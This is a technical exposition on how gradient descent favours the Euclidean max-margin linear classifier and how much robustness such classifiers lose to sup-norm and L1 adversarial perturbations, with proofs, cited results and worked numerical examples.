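# Gradient descent's bias toward the Euclidean max-margin classifier and its vulnerability to sup-norm perturbations

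## Linear classifiers, perturbation norms and margins

Gradient descent is the usual way to train a classifier, a rule that sorts inputs into classes. It adjusts the rule's numerical weights step by step to lower a loss, which measures how badly the rule does on a set of labelled examples. Often many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly, and which one training produces depends on the procedure. Researchers call the procedure's preference among these settings its implicit bias. They know this bias exactly for linear classifiers, where gradient descent tends toward the classifier whose boundary has the greatest Euclidean distance from the nearest training example.

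A large distance between the data and the decision boundary gives some protection against adversarial perturbations, which are small changes chosen to make the classifier err on an input. But much of the research on these perturbations measures their size by the sup-norm, the largest change to any one coordinate, and a boundary that is far from the data in Euclidean distance may be close in the sup-norm. Comparing the two distances requires norms, their duals, and a formula for the distance from a point to a plane.

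### Separable data and the two losses

Write an input as a vector x of d real numbers, such as the brightness values of the pixels in an image, and its label as y = +1 or y = −1. A linear classifier consists of a weight vector w and an offset b. Its output at x is

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b,

and its prediction is the sign of the output. The points with output zero form the decision boundary, which is a line in two dimensions, a plane in three and a hyperplane in general. The prediction is right exactly when y f(x) > 0. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number changes every output but moves neither the boundary nor any prediction.

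Training data (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) are separable if some w and b give yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) > 0 for every i. Data with many coordinates and few examples are easy to separate. If the inputs are linearly independent, which requires at least as many coordinates as examples, the equations w·xᵢ = yᵢ have a solution for any labels, and that w separates the data with b = 0.

The exponential loss exp(−z) and the logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)), where z = y f(x), recur in the theory. Both fall strictly toward zero as z grows. At z = 0 they are 1 and about 0.69; by z = 5 both are about 0.0067, and they hardly differ beyond that. On separable data, neither loss has a minimum when summed over the examples. Doubling w and b in any classifier that separates the data doubles every z and lowers the loss. Repeated doubling drives the loss to zero for every separating direction of w, so its limiting value does not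 distinguish between them.

### Three norms and their unit balls

The L1 norm ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's coordinates, the L2 norm ‖v‖₂ is its Euclidean length, and the sup-norm ‖v‖∞ is the largest absolute value among its coordinates. The unit ball of a norm is the set of vectors with norm at most 1. In the plane, the L1 ball is a diamond with its corners on the axes, the L2 ball is a disc around that diamond, and the sup-norm ball is a square around the disc. The same nesting holds in d dimensions, but the corners of the sup-norm ball lie further outside the L2 ball as d grows, because each corner has every coordinate equal to +1 or −1 and so has Euclidean length √d. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, d is 784, and a shift of 0.1 in every pixel has sup-norm 0.1, L2 norm 2.8 and L1 norm 78.4.

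Each norm therefore describes a different kind of perturbation. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise*, computed small adversarial perturbations of images for a deep network, VGG-19, under several norms. The perturbations were concentrated on a few pixels for norms near L1 and spread over the whole image for norms near the sup-norm. They also point out that rotating the coordinate axes preserves Euclidean length but changes the other norms, so a sup-norm attack makes sense only relative to a choice of coordinates, such as pixels.

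The case for the sup-norm goes back to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Digital images often store 8 bits per pixel and so discard anything finer than 1/255 of the brightness range, and a classifier should not respond to a change smaller than this in every pixel. This argument covers only very small perturbations. For larger ones the choice of norm is a convention, and Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, cautions that neither the sup-norm nor the L2 norm perfectly models human perception.

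### The largest change in the output

Suppose an attacker may add to x any perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. The output of a linear classifier then changes by w·δ, whatever x is. For the sup-norm,

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + … + w_d δ_d ≤ |w₁||δ₁| + … + |w_d||δ_d| ≤ ε(|w₁| + … + |w_d|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Choosing δⱼ = ε sign(wⱼ) in every coordinate turns both inequalities into equalities. Therefore ε sign(w) raises the output the most of any perturbation with sup norm at most ε, by ε times the L1 norm of w. For a point with label y, the attacker uses −yε sign(w), which lowers y f(x) by the same amount.

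Under an L2 budget the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives a largest change of ε‖w‖₂, which the attacker reaches by moving along w itself. Under an L1 budget the best plan is to spend everything on the coordinate with the largest weight, for a change of ε‖w‖∞. All three cases have the form

largest change = ε‖w‖∗, where ‖w‖∗ = max of w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ 1.

The quantity ‖w‖∗ is the dual norm of w. The L1 norm and the sup-norm are dual to each other, and the L2 norm is its own dual. More generally, the dual of the Lp norm is the Lq norm with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

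Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that this effect grows with the number of dimensions. If the d weights have average magnitude m, the sign perturbation changes the output by εmd, even though no coordinate moves by more than ε. They trained a logistic regression model (a linear classifier trained with the logistic loss) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the clean images and 99% of the images perturbed with ε = 0.25, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They reported that people can still read images with that much distortion without difficulty.

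Random noise of the same sup-norm does far less harm, since its contributions to w·δ mostly cancel. If each coordinate moves by ε up or down at random, the output typically changes by ε‖w‖₂, compared with ε‖w‖₁ in the worst case. Franceschi and colleagues proved that, for noise drawn uniformly from the sup-norm ball, the amount needed to flip a linear classifier's prediction with some small fixed probability exceeds the smallest adversarial perturbation by a factor of order ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂. This factor is about √d for a weight vector with a random direction.

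Because the worst perturbation has a closed form, so has the worst-case loss. For the logistic loss under a sup-norm attack it is log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))). (Goodfellow and colleagues print the formula with y multiplying the whole inner bracket, which is correct for y = +1 only.)

### From the largest change to a distance

To carry x to the boundary, a perturbation must change the output by |f(x)|. One of size r can change it by at most r‖w‖∗, and the best one does change it by that much. The smallest size that suffices, which is the distance from x to the boundary, is therefore

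distance = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖∗.

Mangasarian (1997), in *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, derived the projection of a point onto a plane for an arbitrary norm, and later work uses the distance formula to certify robustness. For example, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, certify each correctly classified input of a linear classifier up to a radius equal to the classifier's output on that input divided by the L1 norm of the weights for sup-norm attacks, or by the L2 norm for L2 attacks.

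Take w = (2, −1, 2), b = 0 and the point x = (1, 1, 1) with label +1. The output is 2 − 1 + 2 = 3.

| Norm of the attack | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | A smallest perturbation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sup-norm | ‖w‖₁ = 5 | 3/5 = 0.6 | (−0.6, 0.6, −0.6) |
| L2 | ‖w‖₂ = 3 | 3/3 = 1 | (−2/3, 1/3, −2/3) |
| L1 | ‖w‖∞ = 2 | 3/2 = 1.5 | (−1.5, 0, 0) |

The weight vector (3, 0, 0), again with b = 0, gives the same point the same output, 3, and has the same Euclidean length, so the L2 distance is again 1. But all three of its norms equal 3, so the distance is 1 in each of them. For this point, the two classifiers are equally robust to L2 perturbations, but the one that relies on a single coordinate withstands larger sup-norm perturbations, and the one that spreads its weight withstands larger L1 perturbations. A bias toward Euclidean distance does not account for such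 differences over a whole data set, and how large they can get depends on the dimension and the data.

### Three problems with one solution

The margin of a separating classifier on a data set is the distance from its boundary to the nearest training point,

margin = minᵢ yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) / ‖w‖∗.

Faghri, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias*, take from a textbook, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski's *Robust Optimization*, a result that connects this quantity to attacks on one side and to the size of the weights on the other. Fix any norm for the perturbation. On separable data in which both labels occur, the following problems have the same solutions, up to a rescaling of w and b:

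- Maximally robust classifier: find w and b with the largest ε such that yᵢ(w·(xᵢ + δ) + b) > 0 for every i and every δ with ‖δ‖ < ε.
- Maximum-margin classifier: find w and b with ‖w‖∗ ≤ 1 that make the smallest of the values yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) as large as possible.
- Minimum-norm classifier: find w and b with the smallest ‖w‖∗ such that yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every i.

Perturbations of size below ε can lower yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) by any amount less than ε‖w‖∗. A classifier therefore classifies every perturbed point correctly exactly when yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ ε‖w‖∗ for every i, or equivalently when ε is at most its margin. So the maximally robust classifier is the one with the largest margin. The margin is a ratio that doesn't change when w and b are rescaled together, so we can choose the scale. If we set ‖w‖∗ = 1, the margin equals the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b), and maximizing it is the maximum-margin problem.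 Allowing ‖w‖∗ < 1 as well doesn't change the maximum, because scaling such a w up to norm 1, along with b, enlarges the outputs. If we instead set the smallest value of yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) to 1, the margin equals 1/‖w‖∗, so maximizing it means minimizing ‖w‖∗. Separability guarantees that the smallest value can be positive, and the presence of both labels rules out w = 0.

The equivalence is useful mostly because the minimum-norm problem involves no attack or radius, and theorems about training tend to take the same form. They show that a given procedure finds the separating classifier whose weights are smallest in a particular norm. The equivalence turns each of these theorems into a statement about robustness. The classifier with the smallest L2 norm is the most robust to L2 perturbations, and the one with the smallest L1 norm is the most robust to sup-norm perturbations.

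The minimum-L1-norm solution need not be unique. Suppose the training points are (1, 1) with label +1 and (−1, −1) with label −1. Every weight vector (t, 1 − t) with t between 0 and 1, together with b = 0, has the smallest possible L1 norm, 1, so its decision boundary is as far as possible from the data in the sup-norm. Only (½, ½) has the smallest L2 norm. It is also one of the L1 solutions, so on these two points the Euclidean max-margin classifier is as robust to sup-norm perturbations as any linear classifier can be.

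Theorems about gradient descent often leave out the offset b. Faghri and colleagues mention two remedies, which are to subtract the mean from the data before training or to append to every input a coordinate fixed at 1, whose weight then serves as b. The appended coordinate makes b count toward the norm of the weight vector, even though an attack on the input cannot change that coordinate, so the classifier of least norm may differ slightly from the one in the equivalence.

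For data that are not separable, Mangasarian considered the natural substitute, a plane that minimizes the sum of the misclassified points' distances to it. A set of linear programs solves this problem in polynomial time when distance is measured in the L1 norm, but a related decision problem is NP-complete for every other Lp norm. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, capped the total disturbance over all examples. They showed that, for non-separable data, guarding against the worst such disturbance is equivalent to adding a multiple of ‖w‖∗ to the training loss, which was the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z).

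### What authors mean by "margin"

Papers in this literature use "margin" inconsistently. Steunou and colleagues use it for the raw quantity y f(x), before any division by a norm, which *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) calls the confidence margin. Older writing on support vector machines, the classifiers that made the maximum-margin idea popular, calls y f(x) the functional margin and the Euclidean distance the geometric margin.

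The naming of norms is more confusing. An "L1 margin" may mean the distance in the L1 norm, which is the output divided by ‖w‖∞, or the output divided by ‖w‖₁, which is the distance in the sup-norm. Tsilivis and colleagues use the norm of the attack when they describe a separator that maximizes the sup-norm distance to the training points. Faghri and colleagues label one of their plots by the norm of the weights. Just below the equivalence, they also define the margin with ‖w‖ where the distance formula requires the dual norm ‖w‖∗, an error that is harmless only for L2. A name can also cover a definition that uses one norm for the attack and another for the weights. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) defines the "ℓ∞-robust SVM" as the classifier of least L2 norm among those that keep every output at 1 or more under sup-norm perturbations of a given radius. This classifier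 generally differs from the one with the largest sup-norm distance to the data.

From here on, each margin is named after the norm of the perturbation. The sup-norm margin divides by ‖w‖₁, the L2 margin by ‖w‖₂ and the L1 margin by ‖w‖∞. The Euclidean max-margin classifier has the largest L2 margin and the smallest L2 weight norm. The classifier with the largest sup-norm margin is called the minimum-L1 classifier here, after the norm of its weights, though many papers call it the max-L1-margin classifier.

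## Why gradient descent converges to the Euclidean max-margin classifier

When gradient descent minimizes the logistic or exponential loss of a linear classifier on separable data, the direction of the weights converges to that of the Euclidean max-margin classifier, even though the loss contains neither a margin nor a penalty on the size of the weights. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* and remarked that they knew of no earlier mention of it.

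Their theorem concerns classifiers without an offset. Combine each input with its label into a signed input sᵢ = yᵢxᵢ, and call w·sᵢ, which equals yᵢf(xᵢ), its signed output. Gradient descent with step size η repeats the update

w(t+1) = w(t) − η∇L(w(t)), where L(w) = ℓ(w·s₁) + … + ℓ(w·sₙ)

and ℓ is the loss on one example.

### From the gradient to the support vector machine

On separable data, the gradient, which is the sum of the vectors ℓ′(w·sᵢ)sᵢ, is not zero at any finite w. Its inner product with a separating vector w* is a sum of negative terms, because ℓ′ is negative everywhere and every w*·sᵢ is positive, so the gradient cannot vanish. Yet gradient descent on a smooth loss, with small enough steps, drives the gradient toward zero, which can happen here only if every signed output w·sᵢ grows without bound. The loss therefore tends to zero while the length of w tends to infinity,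 and the remaining question is which direction w takes.

For the exponential loss, the negative gradient is the sum of the signed inputs sᵢ, each multiplied by the positive coefficient exp(−w·sᵢ). If two examples have signed outputs w·sᵢ of 10 and 12, the first coefficient is e² ≈ 7 times as large as the second. If w doubles in length, the outputs become 20 and 24 and the ratio rises to e⁴ ≈ 55. At ten times the original length, the ratio is e²⁰, nearly 500 million. Eventually only the examples with the smallest signed output, the support vectors, have any appreciable effect on the gradient.

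Each late step thus adds to w a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Because w grows without bound, the starting point and the early steps become negligible beside the sum of the late ones. If w settles on a direction at all, that direction must be a non-negative combination of support vectors too. Rescale it so that the smallest signed output is 1 and call the result ŵ. Then

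ŵ = α₁s₁ + … + αₙsₙ, with every αᵢ ≥ 0, and αᵢ = 0 whenever ŵ·sᵢ > 1.

These are the first-order optimality (KKT) conditions of the hard-margin support vector machine, which minimizes ‖w‖₂ subject to w·sᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. This minimization is the minimum-norm form of the Euclidean max-margin problem.

A short calculation confirms that the conditions suffice. Let v be any other vector with v·sᵢ ≥ 1 for every i. Then

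ŵ·v = Σ αᵢ(sᵢ·v) ≥ Σ αᵢ = Σ αᵢ(sᵢ·ŵ) = ‖ŵ‖₂².

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, ŵ·v is at most ‖ŵ‖₂‖v‖₂, so v is at least as long as ŵ. The L2 norm appears because the weights are a combination of the signed inputs. For the minimum-L1 classifier, the combination Σ αᵢsᵢ must instead equal the sign of the weight (+1 or −1) in every coordinate where the weight is nonzero, and lie between −1 and 1 in the others. Summing gradient steps does not generally produce weights that satisfy this condition.

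### The theorem and its conditions

This argument takes for granted that the direction of w converges, and it leaves the speed open. The full theorem settles both. From any starting point,

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where log is the natural logarithm and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every separable data set. In the exceptional cases some support vector has αᵢ = 0, and the remainder may then grow, but no faster than log log t, so the limiting direction is the same. Data drawn from a continuous distribution avoid these cases with probability one.

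Logarithmic growth of w is consistent with the size of the steps. If w is close to ŵ log t, a support vector has signed output close to log t and contributes exp(−log t) = 1/t to the gradient, and steps of size 1/t add up to log t. In the proof, Soudry and colleagues substitute this form of w into the update and show that the terms of order 1/t cancel. The remaining changes in ρ have a finite sum, except in the degenerate cases.

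The theorem requires the loss to be positive, differentiable and strictly decreasing to zero, with a β-Lipschitz derivative, but the loss need not be convex. Its tail must also be close to exponential: for large u, and after rescaling the data and the step size, −ℓ′(u) must lie between (1 − exp(−μu))exp(−u) and (1 + exp(−νu))exp(−u) for some positive constants μ and ν. The exponential and logistic losses both satisfy this tail condition. The step size must be below 2/(βσ²), where σ is the largest singular value of the data matrix. For the logistic loss, β is 1/4, so the bound is 8/σ². The exponential loss has no such β, but a step size below 1/L(w(0)) is enough.

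Later work partly relaxed the tail condition. In *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018) obtained the same limit for a broad family of losses whose tails fall faster than any power of u, assuming that the weights and the gradients converge in direction. They also showed that a polynomial tail can lead to a different limit. If the loss behaves like 1/u, then −ℓ′ behaves like 1/u², and examples with outputs 10 and 12 have coefficients in the ratio 1.44. The ratio is still 1.44 when the outputs are 100 and 120, so the support vectors never come to dominate the gradient.

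For the logistic loss, gradient descent can converge to the max-margin direction without the theorem's bound on the step size. Wu, Braverman and Lee (2023), in *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, proved this for any constant step size, even one so large that the loss goes up and down. They assume that the support vectors span the data and have positive coefficients. Their proof splits w into a part along ŵ, which grows like log t, and a part perpendicular to it, which converges to a fixed vector.

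With the exponential loss, gradient descent with large steps can fail to converge to the max-margin direction. Wu and colleagues give an example with two signed inputs, (γ, 1) and (γ, −1), where γ is below 1/4 and the max-margin direction is (1, 0). With a step size of 4 or more and a suitable start, the second weight changes sign at every step and stays at least 2γ times as large as the first, while the loss grows without limit. The derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in size, even on a badly misclassified example, but that of the exponential loss has size about 148 at a signed output of −5 and grows as the output decreases.

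### An example in closed form

Take two signed inputs, (1, 0) and (0, 2), and the summed exponential loss

L(w) = exp(−w₁) + exp(−2w₂).

Replace gradient descent by gradient flow, its limit for infinitely small steps, in which w moves continuously with velocity −∇L(w). The two weights then evolve separately. For the first, dw₁/dt = exp(−w₁), so exp(w₁) grows at rate 1. For the second, dw₂/dt = 2exp(−2w₂), so exp(2w₂) grows at rate 4. Starting from zero,

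w₁(t) = log(1 + t) and w₂(t) = ½ log(1 + 4t).

The constraints of the support vector machine are w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, ½), with an L2 margin of 1/‖ŵ‖₂ ≈ 0.894. The ratio w₂/w₁ should therefore approach 0.5. It starts near 2, because w first moves along (1, 2), and then falls very slowly.

| Time t | Loss | w₂/w₁ | Angle between w and ŵ | L2 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.774 | 11.2° | 0.791 |
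| 10³ | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.600 | 4.4° | 0.857 |
| 10⁶ | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.550 | 2.3° | 0.876 |
| 10¹² | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² | 0.525 | 1.1° | 0.885 |
| Limit | 0 | 0.5 | 0° | 0.894 |

For large t, log(1 + 4t) is close to log t + log 4. Subtracting ŵ log t from the weights leaves a remainder that tends to (0, log 2). The direction improves only because ŵ log t grows while this remainder approaches a nonzero constant, so the error in the ratio is about (log 2)/log t. Squaring the training time therefore halves the error. Bringing the ratio within ε of its limit takes a training time of about 2^(1/ε), which is about 10³⁰ for ε = 0.01.

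The general rates have the same form. Soudry and colleagues show that, for almost every data set, the distance between w/‖w‖₂ and ŵ/‖ŵ‖₂ falls like 1/log t, as does the gap between the current L2 margin and the largest one, while the loss falls like 1/t. Their constructions show that these rates are essentially the best possible for gradient descent with a fixed step size. A tiny training loss is therefore not evidence that the margin is near its maximum or that the classifier has stopped changing. The loss on held-out data can also rise while the number of held-out errors falls. If ŵ misclassifies even one held-out example, the logistic loss on that set eventually grows like log t because the weights keep getting longer.

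How much this slowness matters depends on the accuracy required. Bao (2026), in *Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics*, studied the early stage of training with the exponential loss. In simulations, w turned toward ŵ long before its length had finished growing. Similarly, most of the rotation in the table is over by t = 10. The accompanying theorem guarantees only rough alignment in that stage. For inputs of length at most 1 and a largest L2 margin of γ, the guarantee typically extends to cosines of up to about √γ, or an angle of 60° when γ = 0.25. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, cites a result by Shamir that after comparatively few iterations the classifier has a large enough margin on enough of the training data to avoid overfitting. That is reassuring about test accuracy, but the margin as defined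 here depends on the single nearest training point, which may not be among the points that result covers.

Convergence is slow because the gradient vanishes, not because of the path the weights take. In continuous time, dividing the gradient by its length changes only the speed along that path. The length of w then grows linearly in time instead of logarithmically, and the error in direction shrinks like 1/t. For discrete steps with the exponential loss, Nacson and colleagues proved that normalizing the gradient improves the rate for the margin to log t/√t. Later analyses improved this rate to 1/t, and to log t/t² with accelerated methods, as summarized in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026). All of these methods approach the same Euclidean max-margin solution.

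### Steps in other norms

Among all small changes to w of a given L2 length, gradient descent takes the one that lowers the loss the most. Steepest descent generalizes this by measuring the length of the step in any chosen norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) proved that on separable data, with the exponential loss and small enough steps, steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ drives the ratio minᵢ w·sᵢ/‖w‖ to its largest possible value. With the L2 norm, this is the Euclidean max-margin result. With the L1 norm, the method becomes coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest partial derivative, and the ratio becomes the sup-norm margin. With the sup-norm, it becomes sign gradient descent, which moves every weight by the same amount, and the ratio becomes the L1 margin. Faghri and colleagues concluded that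 gradient descent, coordinate descent and sign gradient descent lead to linear classifiers with maximal robustness on the training data to L2, sup-norm and L1 attacks respectively, without any adversarial examples in training. Since the loss and the data are the same in all three cases, gradient descent maximizes the Euclidean margin because it measures steps in the L2 norm.

The match between the step's norm and the margin's norm depends on a loss that has no finite minimum. With the squared loss, Gunasekar and colleagues found that steepest descent in a norm other than L2 can end at a solution that is not the nearest one in that norm, even with infinitely small steps. The weights stay finite under this loss, so the early steps still affect the final solution. The limits of some other methods with non-Euclidean steps also lack a simple description. AdaGrad, which divides each coordinate's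 step by a running measure of its past gradients, can converge to a direction that depends on the starting point and the step size. The limit of Adam, a related method, depends on a small constant in its update rule.

### Vanishing penalties

An explicit penalty on the weights can lead to the same classifiers. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions*, considered the weights that minimize

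L(w) + λ‖w‖ₚᵖ

and let the strength λ of the penalty go to zero. On separable data the minimizers then converge in direction to the classifier that maximizes minᵢ w·sᵢ/‖w‖ₚ, provided that this classifier is unique. A vanishing L2 penalty gives the Euclidean max-margin classifier, and a vanishing L1 penalty gives the minimum-L1 classifier.

Their proof compares two separating vectors of norm 1 whose smallest signed outputs, or margins, are m₁ and m₂, with m₁ > m₂. When both are multiplied by r, the total exponential loss on n examples is at most n exp(−rm₁) for the first and at least exp(−rm₂) for the second. The first loss is certainly lower once r exceeds (log n)/(m₁ − m₂), which is about 690 for 1,000 examples and a difference of 0.01. As λ goes to zero, the norm of the minimizer goes to infinity and so exceeds this threshold for any such pair. The two scaled vectors have the same norm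 and therefore the same penalty, so the one with the larger margin has the lower regularized loss. The argument works for any loss ℓ for which ℓ((1 − ε)u)/ℓ(u) goes to infinity as u grows, for every positive ε, which again excludes polynomial tails.

Gradient descent and the L2-regularized minimizer follow different paths to the same max-margin classifier. The minimizer for a fixed positive λ is generally not a max-margin classifier, just as gradient descent has not reached one at any finite time. But running gradient descent for long enough on separable data selects the same linear classifier as adding a very weak L2 penalty. The corresponding procedure for L1 is boosting, a form of coordinate descent that builds a classifier by adding simple rules one at a time. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie (2004) showed in *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* that boosting approximately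 minimizes its loss under an L1 constraint that loosens as the iterations proceed.

### Rotating the inputs

A symmetry of gradient descent shows why it cannot favour the coordinate axes, whatever the data. Let R be a rotation of the input space, and replace every signed input sᵢ by Rsᵢ. Because w·(Rsᵢ) = (Rᵀw)·sᵢ, the new loss at w equals the old loss at Rᵀw, and its gradient there is R∇L(Rᵀw). Suppose that training on the original data has reached w(t), and that training on the rotated data has reached Rw(t). The next step on the rotated data gives

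Rw(t) − ηR∇L(w(t)) = Rw(t+1).

If both runs start from zero, the weights in the rotated run equal R times the original weights at the start, since R0 = 0, and so at every later step. Rotating the data therefore only rotates the learned weights, and the prediction on a rotated test input equals the original prediction on the unrotated input.

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learning algorithm with this last property rotationally invariant. Logistic regression with an L2 penalty has the property, because rotation preserves Euclidean length, but logistic regression with an L1 penalty does not. Ng studied ordinary accuracy when most features are irrelevant. For any rotationally invariant algorithm, there is a classification task with one relevant feature that requires a number of training examples at least proportional to the total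 number of features. With an L1 penalty, the number of examples needed to do nearly as well as the best classifier that uses only a few features grows logarithmically with the total number of features. In an experiment with 100 training examples and one relevant feature among up to 1,000, the error of the L2 method approached 50% as irrelevant features were added, while the error of the L1 method stayed low.

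Rotating the data and the classifier together preserves every L2 margin but can change the sup-norm margins, and therefore how large a sup-norm attack must be to change a prediction. Take the training points (1, 0) with label +1 and (−1, 0) with label −1. Multiplying each point by its label gives the same signed input, (1, 0). Gradient descent from zero learns weights along (1, 0), so the L2 and sup-norm margins are both 1, the largest possible in each norm. If the data are rotated so that the signed input becomes (0.8, 0.6), the learned weights point along (0.8, 0.6) and the L2 margin is still 1. The sup-norm margin falls to 1/1.4 ≈ 0.71, although a classifier that uses only the first coordinate would have a sup-norm margin of 0.8.

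## How much robustness to sup-norm and L1 attacks the Euclidean solution can lose

In the rotated example, gradient descent reached a sup-norm margin of 0.71, while another classifier had 0.8. The loss cannot be much larger with only two coordinates. With d coordinates, the sup-norm and L1 margins of the Euclidean max-margin classifier can each be smaller than the best possible by a factor of order √d. For an input with about 10,000 coordinates, the classifier may fail when every coordinate moves by 0.02, although another linear classifier tolerates any change smaller than 1 in each coordinate.

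### Two bounds of √d

Any vector w with d coordinates satisfies

‖w‖∞ ≤ ‖w‖₂ ≤ ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂ and ‖w‖₂ ≤ √d ‖w‖∞.

The bound ‖w‖₁ ≤ √d ‖w‖₂ follows from applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to the absolute values of the entries of w and a vector of ones. The last bound holds because ‖w‖₂² is a sum of d squares, none larger than ‖w‖∞².

Let m(w) be the smallest signed output of w on the training data, ŵ the Euclidean max-margin classifier and γ its L2 margin. Then

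sup-norm margin of ŵ = m(ŵ)/‖ŵ‖₁ ≥ m(ŵ)/(√d ‖ŵ‖₂) = γ/√d.

For any other separating classifier v,

sup-norm margin of v = m(v)/‖v‖₁ ≤ m(v)/‖v‖₂ ≤ γ,

since no classifier has an L2 margin above γ. The best sup-norm margin is therefore at most γ, and that of ŵ is at least γ/√d, so ŵ loses at most a factor of √d.

The L1 margin of ŵ is m(ŵ)/‖ŵ‖∞, which is at least γ. Any other v has an L1 margin of m(v)/‖v‖∞ ≤ √d m(v)/‖v‖₂ ≤ √d γ. So ŵ again loses at most a factor of √d, which is 28 for a 28-by-28-pixel greyscale image.

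The same inequalities apply to linear regression, with the minimum-L2-norm solution that fits the data in place of ŵ. Ribeiro and Schön (2022), in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks*, used them to bound the prediction error under attack. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, bounded the extra error that an attack causes. Their bound grows with √d for sup-norm attacks on the minimum-L2-norm solution.

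### A sharper bound from the weights alone

When d > 1, the Euclidean solution ŵ never loses a factor of exactly √d in sup-norm robustness. A loss that large would require all the weights of ŵ to have the same absolute value, and a second classifier with a single nonzero weight to have the same L2 margin γ. Both can't hold, because the Euclidean max-margin classifier is unique.

The optimality conditions of the support vector machine give a better bound. Scale ŵ so that its smallest signed output is 1. Those conditions then imply that every v with signed outputs of at least 1 satisfies ŵ·v ≥ ‖ŵ‖₂². Since ŵ·v is also at most ‖ŵ‖∞‖v‖₁, the L1 norm of v is at least ‖ŵ‖₂²/‖ŵ‖∞, and its sup-norm margin is at most ‖ŵ‖∞/‖ŵ‖₂². The sup-norm margin of ŵ is 1/‖ŵ‖₁. Dividing the two gives

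best sup-norm margin / sup-norm margin of ŵ ≤ ‖ŵ‖₁‖ŵ‖∞ / ‖ŵ‖₂².

Using ŵ·v ≤ ‖ŵ‖₁‖v‖∞ instead gives the same bound for the loss in L1 margin. The bound depends only on the direction of the trained weights, so computing it doesn't require finding a better classifier. It equals 1 if all the weights have the same absolute value or if only one weight is nonzero. In either case, ŵ is as robust to sup-norm and L1 attacks as any linear classifier.

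For the rotated example, with weights along (0.8, 0.6), the bound is 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, exactly the ratio of 0.8 to 0.71. With several training points, the bound can overestimate the loss of robustness. The signed inputs (1, 0) and (0, 2) gave ŵ = (1, ½), for which the bound is 1.2. But any separating classifier with signed outputs of at least 1 needs w₁ ≥ 1 and w₂ ≥ ½, so ŵ also has the smallest possible L1 norm and loses no robustness to sup-norm attacks.

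### One strong coordinate and many weak ones

Suppose the training set is a single point x with label +1, whose first coordinate is 1 and whose other 10,000 coordinates are all 0.01. The boundary passes through the origin. (Adding the mirror image −x with label −1 would change nothing, because multiplying its input by its label also gives x.) Every gradient is a multiple of x, so gradient descent from zero moves along x from the first step, and the Euclidean solution is proportional to x.

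The norms of x are ‖x‖₁ = 1 + 100 = 101, ‖x‖₂ = √(1 + 1) ≈ 1.414 and ‖x‖∞ = 1. With w = x, the output is x·x = 2, and dividing 2 by each norm gives the margins in the first row.

| Classifier | Weights | Sup-norm margin | L2 margin | L1 margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean max-margin | x | 2/101 ≈ 0.0198 | 1.414 | 2 |
| Minimum-L1 | first coordinate only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Least sup-norm weights | all equal | 0.0101 | 1.01 | 101 |

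The Euclidean solution takes half of its output from the first coordinate and half from the 10,000 weak coordinates combined. Lowering every coordinate by 0.0198 leaves the first at 0.98 and turns each weak coordinate from 0.01 to about −0.0098. The weak coordinates then contribute −0.98 in total, which brings the output to zero. A classifier that uses only the first coordinate has an L2 margin about 30% smaller than the Euclidean solution's and a sup-norm margin 50.5 times as large.

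The most efficient L1 attack on the Euclidean solution changes only the first coordinate, moving it from 1 to −1, for a total change of 2. With equal weights, a given change has the same effect in every coordinate, and the attacker needs a total change of 101, which is again 50.5 times as much.

The ratios agree because, for one point, the best margins are simply the norms of x: ‖x‖∞ against sup-norm attacks and ‖x‖₁ against L1 attacks. The Euclidean solution has margins ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁ and ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖∞. Both losses are therefore

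‖x‖₁‖x‖∞ / ‖x‖₂² = 101 × 1 / 2 = 50.5,

so a single point always attains the sharper bound.

To find the largest possible value, scale x so that its largest coordinate is 1. For a given sum of the other absolute values, their squares add up to the least when they are all equal to some number a. The loss is then

(1 + (d − 1)a) / (1 + (d − 1)a²).

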